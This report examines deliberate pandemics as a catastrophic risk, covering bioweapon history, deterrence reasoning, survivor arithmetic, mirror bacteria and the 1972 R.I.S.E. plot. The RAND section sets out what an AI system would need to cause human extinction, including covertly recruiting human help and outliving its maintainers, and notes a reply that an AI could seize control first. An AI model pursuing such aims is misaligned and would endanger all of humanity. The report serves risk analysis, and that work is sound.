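# Deliberate pandemics as a catastrophic risk: who might release one and what would deter them

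## What a deliberate pandemic is and how the risk is argued

A deliberate pandemic is a worldwide epidemic that someone starts on purpose, with a natural or an engineered pathogen. No known pandemic began this way, but states and small groups have used disease as a weapon for centuries. Some researchers argue that a future attack could kill enough people to end civilisation, or even the human species. Sceptics reply that almost nobody with the means to start such a pandemic would want to, because the disease would also reach their own country, family and followers. The dispute is partly about biology and technology, but largely about who would want such an outcome, whether they could limit the harm, and what might deter them.

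### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

Most new human diseases begin in nature, when a pathogen crosses from animals into people. Ebola, HIV and most strains of influenza arrived that way. Others begin by accident, when a pathogen escapes from the people who study or store it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, gives several examples. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people in the surrounding city. In 2004 two researchers at a disease-control institute in Beijing were exposed to the SARS virus, which set off an outbreak.

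An outbreak is deliberate if someone causes it on purpose. British officers conspired in 1763 to give smallpox-contaminated blankets to Indigenous people during Pontiac's Rebellion, and Germany ran a covert campaign in the First World War to infect the Allies' horses and mules. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports 18 cases, drawn from academic histories covering 1915 to 2000, in which states used or may have used biological weapons. Attacks by individuals and small groups have mostly failed. A risk assessment cited in the paper lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes or threats, and only the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed anyone.

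The same pathogen could start an outbreak by any of these routes, and the first patients might look the same to their doctors. Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was deliberate and who caused it. It can take years or fail altogether; scientists still dispute whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from an animal or from a research-related incident. Attribution matters because a deliberate pandemic, unlike a natural one, is started by someone who might have been dissuaded.

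The argument also depends heavily on whether an agent is contagious. Anthrax, for practical purposes, does not pass from person to person, which is why the deaths at Sverdlovsk were confined to people whom the escaped spores had reached. Someone who attacks with a non-contagious agent can therefore form a rough idea of who will suffer. If the agent is contagious, the victims go on to infect people whom the attacker never chose. Controllability is the term for how far an attacker can limit who is harmed once a disease is spreading. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War show how widely the harm can vary. According to the records that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, an attack caused 330 casualties on average, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

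These weapons are alarming because they are hard to control. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, observe that contagious agents have, at least at first glance, no upper limit to their spread. They conclude that, of all existing weapons, only those based on biotechnology could even plausibly let terrorists directly threaten humanity with something they made themselves. But the difficulty of controlling contagious agents also makes them a bad choice for anyone who wants to harm a particular enemy.

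### Three levels of harm

Writers on the subject often run together outcomes that differ enormously in size. Three levels need separate names.

A mass-casualty attack kills or injures many people, possibly millions, while organised society carries on. A civilisation-scale pandemic kills or disables enough people to threaten the collapse of organised society worldwide, but leaves survivors. An extinction-level pandemic leaves no survivors, or too few for humanity to recover. An "existential risk" is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a civilisation-scale pandemic counts as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuild. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use six levels, from "incidents" with at most tens of deaths up to "global catastrophic risk", which they set loosely at 100 million deaths, and then extinction.

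WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic at 22.1 million between 2020 and 2023. Excess deaths are those above the number that earlier trends would predict. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over that period. The gap comes partly from underreporting and partly from indirect deaths, such as those of patients whose care the pandemic disrupted.

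The toll of the 1918 influenza is much less certain. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the accounts*, estimated about 50 million deaths but thought the true toll might be as high as 100 million because many deaths were unregistered or misdiagnosed. In *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018), the Dutch research institute Nivel reports an estimate of 15 million deaths in 1918 and another 2.5 million in 1919, based on mortality statistics from the period, and calls totals above 25 million unrealistic. Patterson and Pyle's 1991 estimate falls in between. The choice of estimate depends heavily on how far one trusts the surviving records. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) compares these estimates with a world population of about 1.8 billion; the last column below applies the same shares to 8 billion people.

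| Pandemic and estimate | Deaths | Share of world population | Equivalent among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza, Nivel | about 17.4 million | just under 1% | 76 million |
| 1918 influenza, Patterson and Pyle | 24.7–39.3 million | 1.3–2.1% | 108–172 million |
| 1918 influenza, Johnson and Mueller | 50 million | 2.7% | 218 million |
| 1918 influenza, Johnson and Mueller, upper figure | 100 million | about 5.4% | 437 million |
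| COVID-19, reported deaths | 7.0 million | 0.09% | 7.0 million |
| COVID-19, excess deaths | 22.1 million | 0.28% | 22.1 million |

Even on the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza belongs to the lowest of the three levels. Governments kept functioning and the world population soon resumed its growth. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* similarly finds that no past outbreak came near extinction or did discernible long-run damage to global civilisation on the scale that worries its author. A civilisation-scale pandemic would have to be considerably worse than 1918. How much worse is unknown, because there is no set death rate at which a society stops functioning, and a disease that disables the people who run power and water systems could do more damage than its death toll suggests.

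The closest precedents are regional. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Native American peoples who met European diseases without immunity, among them the Massachusett, who lost 86% of their population, and the Western Abenaki, who lost 98%. Those figures describe the destruction of whole societies. They also show how far even that is from extinction. If a pandemic killed 98% of people alive today, some 160 million would remain. (Whether any disease could close that last gap is a biological question with a literature of its own.)

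### The argument for concern

The case for taking the risk seriously has the form of a chain:

1. Someone wants the outcome.
2. That person or group is able to attempt it.
3. The release succeeds, in the sense that people begin to infect one another.
4. The disease spreads worldwide.
5. The response fails to contain it or to limit the damage.

The catastrophe needs every link to hold, so its probability is the product of five probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links have held:

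P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links had a one-in-ten chance. The chance of all five happening would be one in 100,000. Sceptics find the danger remote mainly because the chances multiply in this way. It also means that defenders do not need a perfect barrier at any link, since halving the chance of any one link halves the overall chance.

Multiplication can mislead, though, if it treats the links as independent. Wanting to cause a pandemic and being able to cause one appear to be negatively correlated. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute much of the world's safety so far to this pattern, in which the states that could develop biological weapons have largely chosen not to, while the people most eager for mass death have usually lacked the skill. Multiplying the share of people who want a pandemic by the share who could cause one would therefore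 give too high an estimate. The estimate would also be sensitive to any change in who is capable. To use invented figures again, if one person in a million wanted a catastrophe and one in 100,000 could attempt it, assuming independence would give 0.08 such people in a world of 8 billion, so probably none. If one in 1,000 could attempt it, the same calculation would give eight.

The intent required also depends on the level of harm. For an extinction-level pandemic, the first link most naturally means omnicidal intent, the wish to kill all or nearly all human beings. A civilisation-scale pandemic does not require that wish, because someone might intend a limited outbreak and misjudge how far it would spread. The level of harm also changes what counts as a failed response in the final link. A response that saved half the world's population would prevent extinction, even though it would have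 failed badly by any ordinary standard.

Few of those who make this argument think the full chain of events is likely. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who consider several routes to catastrophe besides disease, think terrorism could cause existential harm in theory but judge the likelihood "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. The case for spending money on the problem rests on the size of the loss. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that because extinction would also remove all future generations, a small reduction in its probability can be worth more than a large reduction in ordinary outbreaks. Readers who give future generations little weight will find this less persuasive, but the case does not depend entirely on those generations, because a civilisation-scale pandemic would also kill a great many people who are already alive.

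### The self-defeat objection

The most interesting objection concerns the first step in the chain, that someone wants a pandemic. People who organise violence nearly always want something from it. A government wants territory or security, an insurgent movement wants to rule a population, and a terrorist group wants to frighten one public and win over another. Each aim requires particular people, institutions or places to survive, and an uncontrolled pandemic would destroy them along with the enemy. Kallenborn and Ackerman raise this objection before answering it. If terrorists are rational political actors, they ask, "what conceivable reason could they have for destroying themselves" and the society they hope to influence?

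The strongest form of the objection is that the organisations with the money, trained staff, premises and time for an ambitious biological programme also have the most to lose. The programme's members must cooperate, so a leader who wanted universal death would have to find colleagues who shared the wish, or deceive them for years. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept much of this. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would like to exterminate humanity, but they are reassured that a lone individual would currently find it much harder to act on that wish than a group would, and that far fewer belief systems could unite a group around it. The objection is also stronger for worse pandemics, because they are less likely to spare anything the attacker values.

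History is consistent with the self-defeat objection but cannot settle whether it is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to develop or deploy a weapon that would pose an existential risk. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that capable states may have held back because of the "opprobrium" that use would bring, the risk of blowback (harm that returns to the attacker's own side), or both. Only blowback supports the self-defeat objection. Opprobrium depends on other people's reactions and on norms such as the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty in force since 1975, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. A state that refrained only for fear of disgrace might reconsider if it expected to keep its part secret.

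The objection rests on two assumptions. One is that attackers have something to preserve. This is true of nearly all governments and political movements, but not of anyone who wants to kill everyone, and it may not be true of believers who expect to be saved or reborn after the destruction. It can also stop being true over time, since a ruler who had a country to protect a year ago may feel that nothing is left worth protecting once defeat and death are certain.

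The other assumption is that attackers know the harm cannot be contained. But they act on what they believe about the disease, and they may be wrong. An attacker who is confident that an outbreak will stay abroad, or that their own people are safe from it, has no self-interested reason to hold back and needs no unusual ideology to attack. If they are mistaken, the resulting pandemic will be just as large as if they had intended it. The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt deliberate extinction than to doubt a civilisation-scale pandemic that begins as a more limited attack. It hardly applies to non-contagious weapons, because attackers can expect to avoid being harmed by them.

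### Deterrence as an inequality

If some attackers would not restrain themselves, can others discourage them? Deterrence is the practice of discouraging someone from an action they might otherwise take. A single inequality captures the reasoning. An attack is unattractive when

p × V < C

where p is the chance that the release succeeds, V is the value of success to the attacker, and C is the expected cost. All three are the attacker's own estimates. The cost has several parts: the effort of the attempt, the chance of being identified multiplied by the severity of the punishment, and any harm that the attacker expects to suffer from the disease. The self-defeat objection amounts to the claim that this last part is so large, for nearly everyone, that nothing else needs to be added.

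If an attacker does not expect blowback, the decision depends on the other terms. Suppose p is one half and V is 100, in whatever units the attacker cares about. The attempt takes 5 units of effort, and the attacker has a one-in-four chance of being identified and then punished, which would be a loss of 100. The expected gain is 50 and the expected loss, including effort, is 30, so the attack looks worthwhile.

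Deterrence by punishment raises C by threatening a cost after the attack. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* traces the idea to the nuclear theory of the 1960s, in which the defender promises retaliation damaging enough to outweigh the value of the attacker's goals. In the example, doubling the chance of identification raises the expected cost to 55, which is enough to deter the attacker. Punishment therefore depends heavily on attribution, which is why it is weaker against disease than against missiles. Siegmann's *Deterrence without destruction* calls deterrence by punishment inapplicable to biological attacks, pointing to the unresolved argument over the origin of COVID-19. That seems too strong, because uncertain attribution weakens the threat without removing it, and a government that would lose everything if exposed might be deterred by even a modest chance of identification.

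Deterrence by denial lowers p, the attack's chance of success. If p in the example falls from one half to one fifth, the expected gain drops to 20 and the attack is no longer worthwhile for the attacker, even though nobody has threatened anything new.

Deterrence by resilience lowers V by limiting the damage and speeding recovery, so that even a successful release gains the attacker little. Halving V to 50 leaves an expected gain of 25, again below the cost. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues favour this approach because it can work without clear attribution or a credible threat of retaliation. Their version also includes measures to prevent attacks, which this report classes as denial, though the two approaches overlap in practice.

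A defence deters only if the attacker knows about it and believes in it, because attackers act on their own estimates of the terms. A secret stockpile of medicines would save lives after a release but could not have discouraged one. This is partly why *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays from the nonprofit NTI (2024), treats a state's intentions as something outsiders can shape. In one essay, Yassif, Korol and Kane propose changing a state's cost–benefit analysis through greater transparency, stronger attribution and better-defined accountability. All three measures depend on the government weighing costs and having something to lose.

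An actor who wants to die is harder to deter, because neither punishment nor the prospect of catching the disease matters to such a person. In the example, the expected cost falls from 30 to the 5 units of effort. The probability of success still matters, because someone willing to die for an outcome presumably cares whether it happens. With V at 100, denial would have to push the chance of success below 5%, compared with 30% for the attacker who fears punishment. A poor chance of success that is still above 5% might persuade the person to choose a different weapon, which would prevent the pandemic but not the violence. The effect of resilience depends on what the person wants. An outbreak that health services contain is close to worthless to someone set on killing everyone, but it may be worth a great deal to someone who simply wants to take many others along.

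## Could a released disease kill everyone? RAND's 2025 study

It is far from obvious that any disease could kill every human being. In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The study is formally about AI, but it assumed that the attacker wanted to cause extinction and examined only whether the attempt could succeed, so much of what it found about disease applies to human attackers too.

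### How the study worked

The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that humans seemed too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for any available tool to reach them all. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, since the team might have overlooked it.

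The researchers deliberately set an extreme standard, counting only the death of the whole human species and not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. They examined three technologies commonly regarded as existential threats (nuclear weapons, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the climate) and worked out what an attacker would have to do with each to kill everyone, and what would stand in the way.

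Even if an attacker launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold, dark years that might follow. Ordinary climate change would also leave places where people could live, even if something sped it up. The climate scenario became an extinction threat only when the team considered industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the report called this a potential falsification of its hypothesis.

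In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND team writes that it could not determine whether the pandemic scenario was a likely extinction risk, "but we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer is less guarded and calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat". The team thought it was probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an attacker would have to find and kill them by other means.

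This is largely why Vermeer describes extinction as "immensely challenging". The report lists four things an AI system would need: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing.

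Human attackers would face a version of the last requirement. To kill the people in the last isolated communities, they would need fuel, transport and communications after the society that supplied these had collapsed. They would also have to survive the pandemic and then die without descendants, or the species would continue through them. A group could plausibly plan to be the only survivors, but planning for no survivors is much harder because the plan would also have to kill the people carrying it out.

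The team did not find extinction plausible in any of the study's three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". If that is right, a government that lost control of a more limited attack would be unlikely to cause human extinction by mistake. The study did not examine whether such an attack might end a civilisation.

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) disputed RAND's method in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a system much cleverer than the researchers would not limit itself to the three technologies they had thought of. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI system that gained control this way could cause extinction later.

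That is a serious objection to the study's conclusions about AI. It is much weaker for a deliberate pandemic, because releasing a disease does not give someone control over the survivors. The Observatory also highlighted a point that the report's sceptical headline tends to obscure. The RAND team thought it plausible that various human actors could carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in future, but doubted whether such an attack could kill everybody.

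### The arithmetic of survivors

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty with a pathogen that is 99.99% lethal. If it infected all 8 billion people alive today, the number of survivors would be

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Each extra nine in the death rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the number of survivors by nine tenths, so the rate would have to be extremely close to 100% before so few people were left.

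| Share of 8 billion people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

The example is generous to the attacker, because it assumes that the disease reaches everyone. Let N be the population, a the share of people who become infected and f the share of infected people who die. Then

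survivors = N × (1 − a × f)

Suppose that f is still 99.99% but 1% of people escape infection. About 80 million people would never catch the disease, and about 800,000 would catch it and recover. Uninfected survivors would outnumber recovered ones by about a hundred to one, which is why the RAND team treated isolated communities as the key limitation.

The arithmetic gives good reason to doubt that a disease alone could kill everyone, but no comparable reason to think civilisation would survive. If 90% of people died, the world's population would fall to roughly its level in the middle of the eighteenth century, but the survivors would lack the farms, trades and animals that fed people then. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Cambridge review of possible causes of extinction, cites the astronomer Martin Rees's point that supply chains are fragile and that cities would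 quickly become uninhabitable if power and food stopped arriving. The review also describes a scenario from Gopal and colleagues in which a pandemic brings down civilisation by disrupting food, water, power and law enforcement, and it could do so at a death rate far below those in the bottom rows of the table.

It is also hard to judge the chances of recovery from the number of survivors alone. If 800,000 survivors were spread evenly across the world's population, a city of one million would have 100 of them and a town of 10,000 would have one, who might never meet another. The same number living together on a few large islands would have neighbours, families and perhaps a working harbour. A few thousand people may be enough to revive the species if they can find one another, feed themselves and raise children. But if those few thousand were scattered around the world, they could be in many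 groups that were each too small to last.

The RAND report also warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to later natural disasters, so the risk of extinction could stay high even if enough people survived the original attack. A bad harvest that a country of 50 million could cover with imports might wipe out a settlement of 500. Someone could therefore accept everything in the table and still doubt that the survivors would ever rebuild, and no one has a comparable case to learn from.

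### Reasons to think a disease would stop short

The 1918 influenza pandemic supports RAND's emphasis on isolation. American Samoa kept the disease out with a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population. Isolation protects only the communities that act before the disease arrives, and an island that imports its food cannot stay closed indefinitely. But a pandemic could cause extinction only if every such refuge failed.

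People elsewhere change their behaviour too. As deaths mount, they stay at home, avoid strangers and keep their children out of school, often before a government tells them to. An outbreak shrinks once each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person, and fear of a very deadly disease would give people a strong reason to limit contact. It is less certain how long they could keep this up, because some people would still have to deliver food and run the water supply.

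People also differ in susceptibility because of their genes, age and past infections. Smallpox left survivors even in populations that had never been exposed to it. Extinction depends on whether the most resistant people survive, not the typical patient, and a population of 8 billion includes many people with unusual resistance. If only one person in 10,000 could survive a given infection, that would again be 800,000 people.

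The most disputed of these limits is a supposed trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. In theory, a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to reach new ones, so milder strains tend to replace it. Australia provided an example in 1950, when it released a virus to get rid of wild rabbits. At first the virus killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but somewhat milder strains soon displaced the original, the surviving rabbits had more resistant offspring, and rabbits remain in Australia today. Biologists disagree about how general this pattern is. Smallpox remained both deadly and widespread for centuries, and even if a disease does become milder, the change may come too late for most of its victims.

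The extinction record of other species is also mildly reassuring. According to a study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Disease may not have been the main cause of those extinctions, and few of the species were as numerous or widespread as humans. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

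The long survival of our species shows that natural diseases seldom or never threaten it with extinction, but it doesn't show the same for engineered diseases that have never existed. Evolution favors pathogens that spread, and killing the host is at most a side effect. A person who wanted to kill might create a pathogen that evolution would be unlikely to produce.

This reply most weakens the arguments from susceptibility and from the trade-off, because they rest on what biologists have seen in natural pathogens. It weakens the arguments from isolation and changes in behaviour less, because a laboratory has much less influence over where people live and what they do when they are frightened, which are the main factors in those arguments. An engineered pathogen would also keep evolving after its release, in directions its maker did not choose. RAND's finding is fairly consistent with this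 difference between the arguments, since the team thought near-total lethality was probably achievable but still thought the remaining communities would be very hard to reach.

Scholars disagree about how likely an engineered agent is to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider it extremely unlikely but possible, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk far higher and another philosopher, David Thorstad, has criticised Ord's figure as too high. (A later section compares the numbers.) ÓhÉigeartaigh himself considers extinction "a very high bar", even for several catastrophes together, and thinks any role disease played would most plausibly be in combination with other causes. He writes that those who study the subject "must fumble in the dark with what we have", because no similar species has died out in a way that could serve as a guide.

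### The appeal against mirror bacteria

Some of these limits might not apply to mirror bacteria, a biological hazard that scientists have identified. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of 38 researchers asked in the journal *Science* that nobody make one, as Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported.

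They were concerned that the natural defences of humans, animals and plants, which evolved against ordinary life, might not work properly against its mirror image. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review quotes them as describing the risk as "of unprecedented scope and scale". If they are right, mirror life would harm crops and wildlife as well as people. A remote community that could wait out a human epidemic would have much less protection from an organism established in the soil around it, and no government could expect to confine the damage to an enemy's territory.

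A mirror bacterium would therefore be uncontrollable as a weapon, and the self-defeat objection applies to it fully. Yet researchers had been working towards one for peaceful reasons. They hoped to learn about the origins of life, and some thought mirror bacteria might make useful drugs, according to Nautilus' *What to know about mirror life*. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the technical report's authors, whose work was behind the appeal, included recipients of a three-million-dollar American government grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build mirror cells. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who co-wrote the report, had once hoped to help create mirror life and now argued against it.

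These researchers held back because they had looked at the consequences and did not want them, not because anyone had threatened them or caught them breaking a rule. They were also giving up relatively little, which helped. Research can continue on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines. A complete mirror organism "offers no practical benefit", according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Restraint would probably have been harder to secure if the dangerous step had also been profitable.

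Institutions have since backed the appeal. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several philanthropic funders said they would not pay for such work. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails "well before mirror life becomes possible".

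These measures are mostly recommendations and voluntary commitments. A ban through the Biological Weapons Convention is one of several ideas under discussion, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Scientists who support the appeal disagree about which earlier lines of research should stop. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote it, told the magazine that the line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because even a small step over it would put the world at risk. Drawing it much earlier would block more useful research.

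Mirror life was still hypothetical in late 2026. BBC Science Focus reported that no group was known to be trying to create it and that experts estimated it was 10 to 30 years away, though The Debrief reported that it was expected to be possible within about a decade. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a proposal from two British universities for detecting mirror organisms with light. The researchers had not yet run any tests, and they called mirror life a "low-likelihood but high-severity" threat.

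Some scientists doubt the severity as well. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is not strong, that some existing antibiotics should still work, and that drug-resistant natural pathogens are probably the greater danger. Researchers can safely test parts of this disagreement by studying how immune systems and antibiotics respond to individual mirror molecules. But they cannot settle it completely without making the organism, so even someone persuaded by Perrin has reason to be cautious.

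The appeal's supporters do not think voluntary restraint will be enough. Several of them write in Think Global Health that if the technology became feasible, it is hard to see how anyone could stop "a sufficiently motivated bad actor". The researchers who changed their minds did so because they feared the outcome, so the same warning would not deter someone who wanted it.

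## R.I.S.E., 1972, and people who want humanity to end

A few people have wanted such an outcome and tried to organise it. In January 1972 Chicago police arrested two college students, Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwandner, 19, who planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with people they chose. They called their group R.I.S.E. The main scholarly account comes from W. Seth Carus, whose *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998) surveys the illicit use of biological agents since 1900. Brendan Koerner's *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (2013) quotes from a fuller case study by Carus.

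### The plot in Chicago

The group apparently began in mid-November 1971. A police informant remembered that the R in its name stood for "Reconstruction", the S for "Society" and the E for "Extermination", but had forgotten what the I stood for. Schwandner set out the group's beliefs in a six-page manifesto. He argued that people were destroying themselves and the planet, and that nature could survive only if the human race died out, except for a select group who would live in harmony with nature. He hoped to find eight couples for this group.

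The prosecutor, state's attorney Edward Hanrahan, gave a different account. He called R.I.S.E. a white racist organisation whose members would form the basis of "a new master race", a phrase newspapers were still using six years later. Jonathan Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, instead traces the students' ideas to ecoterrorism and the drug culture of the 1960s. The manifesto is better evidence of Schwandner's beliefs than Hanrahan's public statement, though it cannot show what Pera or the recruits thought. On either account, the plan was for a chosen few to outlive everyone else.

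According to Tucker, the founders first meant to attack the whole world's population, but before they could act they narrowed their target to the residents of five states around Chicago. An attack on that scale might have killed a great many people, but it would have left nearly all of humanity alive, so it could not have achieved what the manifesto called for.

Police believed that the group had seven or eight members. A hospital where Pera volunteered had already thrown him out of its laboratory because his activities alarmed officials. The plot continued until two new recruits, apparently frightened by what the founders intended, went to the police on 16 January. Officers arrested Pera and Schwandner two days later, and police thought the pair had been "within a few days" of an attack. Carus is more sceptical about such plotters in general, and concludes from his survey that the people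 who wanted to cause mass casualties with disease lacked the ability to do so.

Both men skipped bail and reached Cuba through Jamaica, on a small plane they had either hired or hijacked. Cuba later sentenced Schwandner to six years in prison for "counterrevolutionary activities". Carus could not establish what became of him. Petaque and Braden (1978), in *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?*, reported a story from six hijackers whom Cuba had expelled that the director of a Cuban prison had beaten a man to death in 1974. The witness had known the man by another surname, but American officials were almost certain he was Schwandner. Pera went home, surrendered, made a plea agreement and received five years' probation in June 1975. The court apparently ended the probation early, in February 1977.

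### Sixteen survivors

The founders had omnicidal intent, since they wanted nearly everyone dead, but they wanted to survive themselves. Hanrahan said members were to be immunised, and the two informants told police they had already had two injections each. The original plan therefore needed a disease that would reach everyone else on Earth and spare sixteen people.

That is an extraordinary degree of control to expect over an epidemic. The world had about 3.8 billion people in 1972, so the founders wanted roughly four in every billion to live. If RAND's later work is right about how hard isolated communities would be to reach, other survivors would have vastly outnumbered the members of R.I.S.E. The members themselves might not have survived, because a vaccine protects only against the disease it targets, and they would still have needed food, clean water and medical care after the society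 that supplied them collapsed. Even complete success would probably have ended in extinction, since sixteen people are far fewer than the few thousand whom Vermeer thinks could revive the species.

The self-defeat objection therefore applied to R.I.S.E., but it did not deter the founders, who seem to have trusted their injections to protect them. Their aims did rule out some catastrophes because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, a group that wants to repopulate the Earth has no use for a disaster that leaves it uninhabitable. More encouragingly, the recruits went to the police even though the founders had offered them places among the survivors and had begun to immunise them.

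### Three reasons to want the end of the world

Kallenborn and Ackerman use "existential terrorism" to mean violence by a non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They identify three plausible motives for it.

Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a better world can begin only after the present, corrupt one is destroyed. Examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected salvation from extraterrestrial beings. Many believers think a select few will survive to rebuild. Others accept that everyone will die and trust that something immortal will remain or pass to a higher existence, so they have little to lose in a pandemic. Most believers are no danger to strangers because they wait for God or some other outside force to bring the end. In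 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves but attacked no one else. The danger comes from believers who think they must start the destruction themselves.

Extreme environmentalism is the belief that humanity, or at least civilisation, must disappear so that the rest of nature can flourish. In its manifesto, the Gaia Liberation Front describes humankind as an "alien species" and a "cancer". A 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare every other species. Kallenborn and Ackerman classify R.I.S.E. as a radical environmental group, though its hope of a fresh start for a chosen few also resembles cathartic utopianism.

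Much of the evidence for this motive is what people have written or said, and some of them wanted less than extinction. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would give his own life to press a button that killed "millions of people", which would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs and aimed to bring down industrial society. He would have had reason to welcome a civilisation-scale pandemic but not an extinction-level one.

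The third motive, strong negative utilitarianism, comes from moral philosophy. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on well-being, and negative utilitarians, on the usual definition, hold that the only duty is to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued against this theory using the example of a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The theory seems to require the ruler to use the weapon, because people who go on living will suffer at some point and people who no longer exist will not. Smart called a ruler who did so a "benevolent world-exploder".

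Philosophers still argue about what the example proves. Simon Knutsson traces the argument to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius used it against his own view that no amount of good can outweigh certain evils. Knutsson does not think it gives anyone a reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism, because maximising total happiness could also require killing everyone, if that were the only way to make room for enough happier beings.

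The example is also a poor fit for a pandemic, which would be neither instant nor painless. Any survivors, and perhaps their descendants, would live in grief and hardship. Even if nobody survived, animals would go on suffering. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would therefore have a strong reason not to start a pandemic, unless they were confident of killing everyone or gave overwhelming weight to the suffering of future generations. Kallenborn and Ackerman included this motive because it could make mass killing look noble, but in 2023 they knew of no violent group or individual that had openly adopted it.

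### Lone individuals and groups

Kallenborn and Ackerman judge it almost certain that a few people want humanity dead, because 8 billion minds vary so much. Some may want this out of despair, as a murder-suicide on the largest possible scale. Others may have delusions that command it, or a private system of beliefs that is consistent but looks irrational to everyone else. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote Martin Rees's warning that if millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's irrational act, or even mistake, could kill everyone. On this view, there is little point in studying motives because someone will always have a motive.

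Their reassurance that harm on this scale would probably take a group depends on why people join violent groups. People join for many reasons that have little to do with doctrine, such as loyalty to a relative, a love affair or a taste for excitement. Someone might help with a bombing for those reasons, but would rarely accept the death of the whole world, including the relative or the lover. Members would need to share a very rare kind of ideology to accept that.

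R.I.S.E. supports the argument about groups, because recruitment destroyed the plot. If the police count of seven or eight members included the founders, they had found five or six recruits, and two of those informed on them. Suppose that each recruit has a chance r of going to the police, independently of the others. The chance that none of n recruits does so is then

(1 − r)ⁿ

The founders needed 14 recruits to reach 16 members. If r, the chance that a given recruit would inform on the group, were one in ten, they would have had about a 23% chance of keeping the secret. If it were one in three, close to what happened in Chicago, the chance would have been about 0.3%. One small group is a poor basis for estimating r, and the two informants may well have encouraged each other, but even a modest risk per recruit makes exposure likely across 14 recruits.

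The reassurance would be much weaker if technology let one person do the work of a group, because that person would not need to find others who shared their ideology, and fewer people might inform on them.
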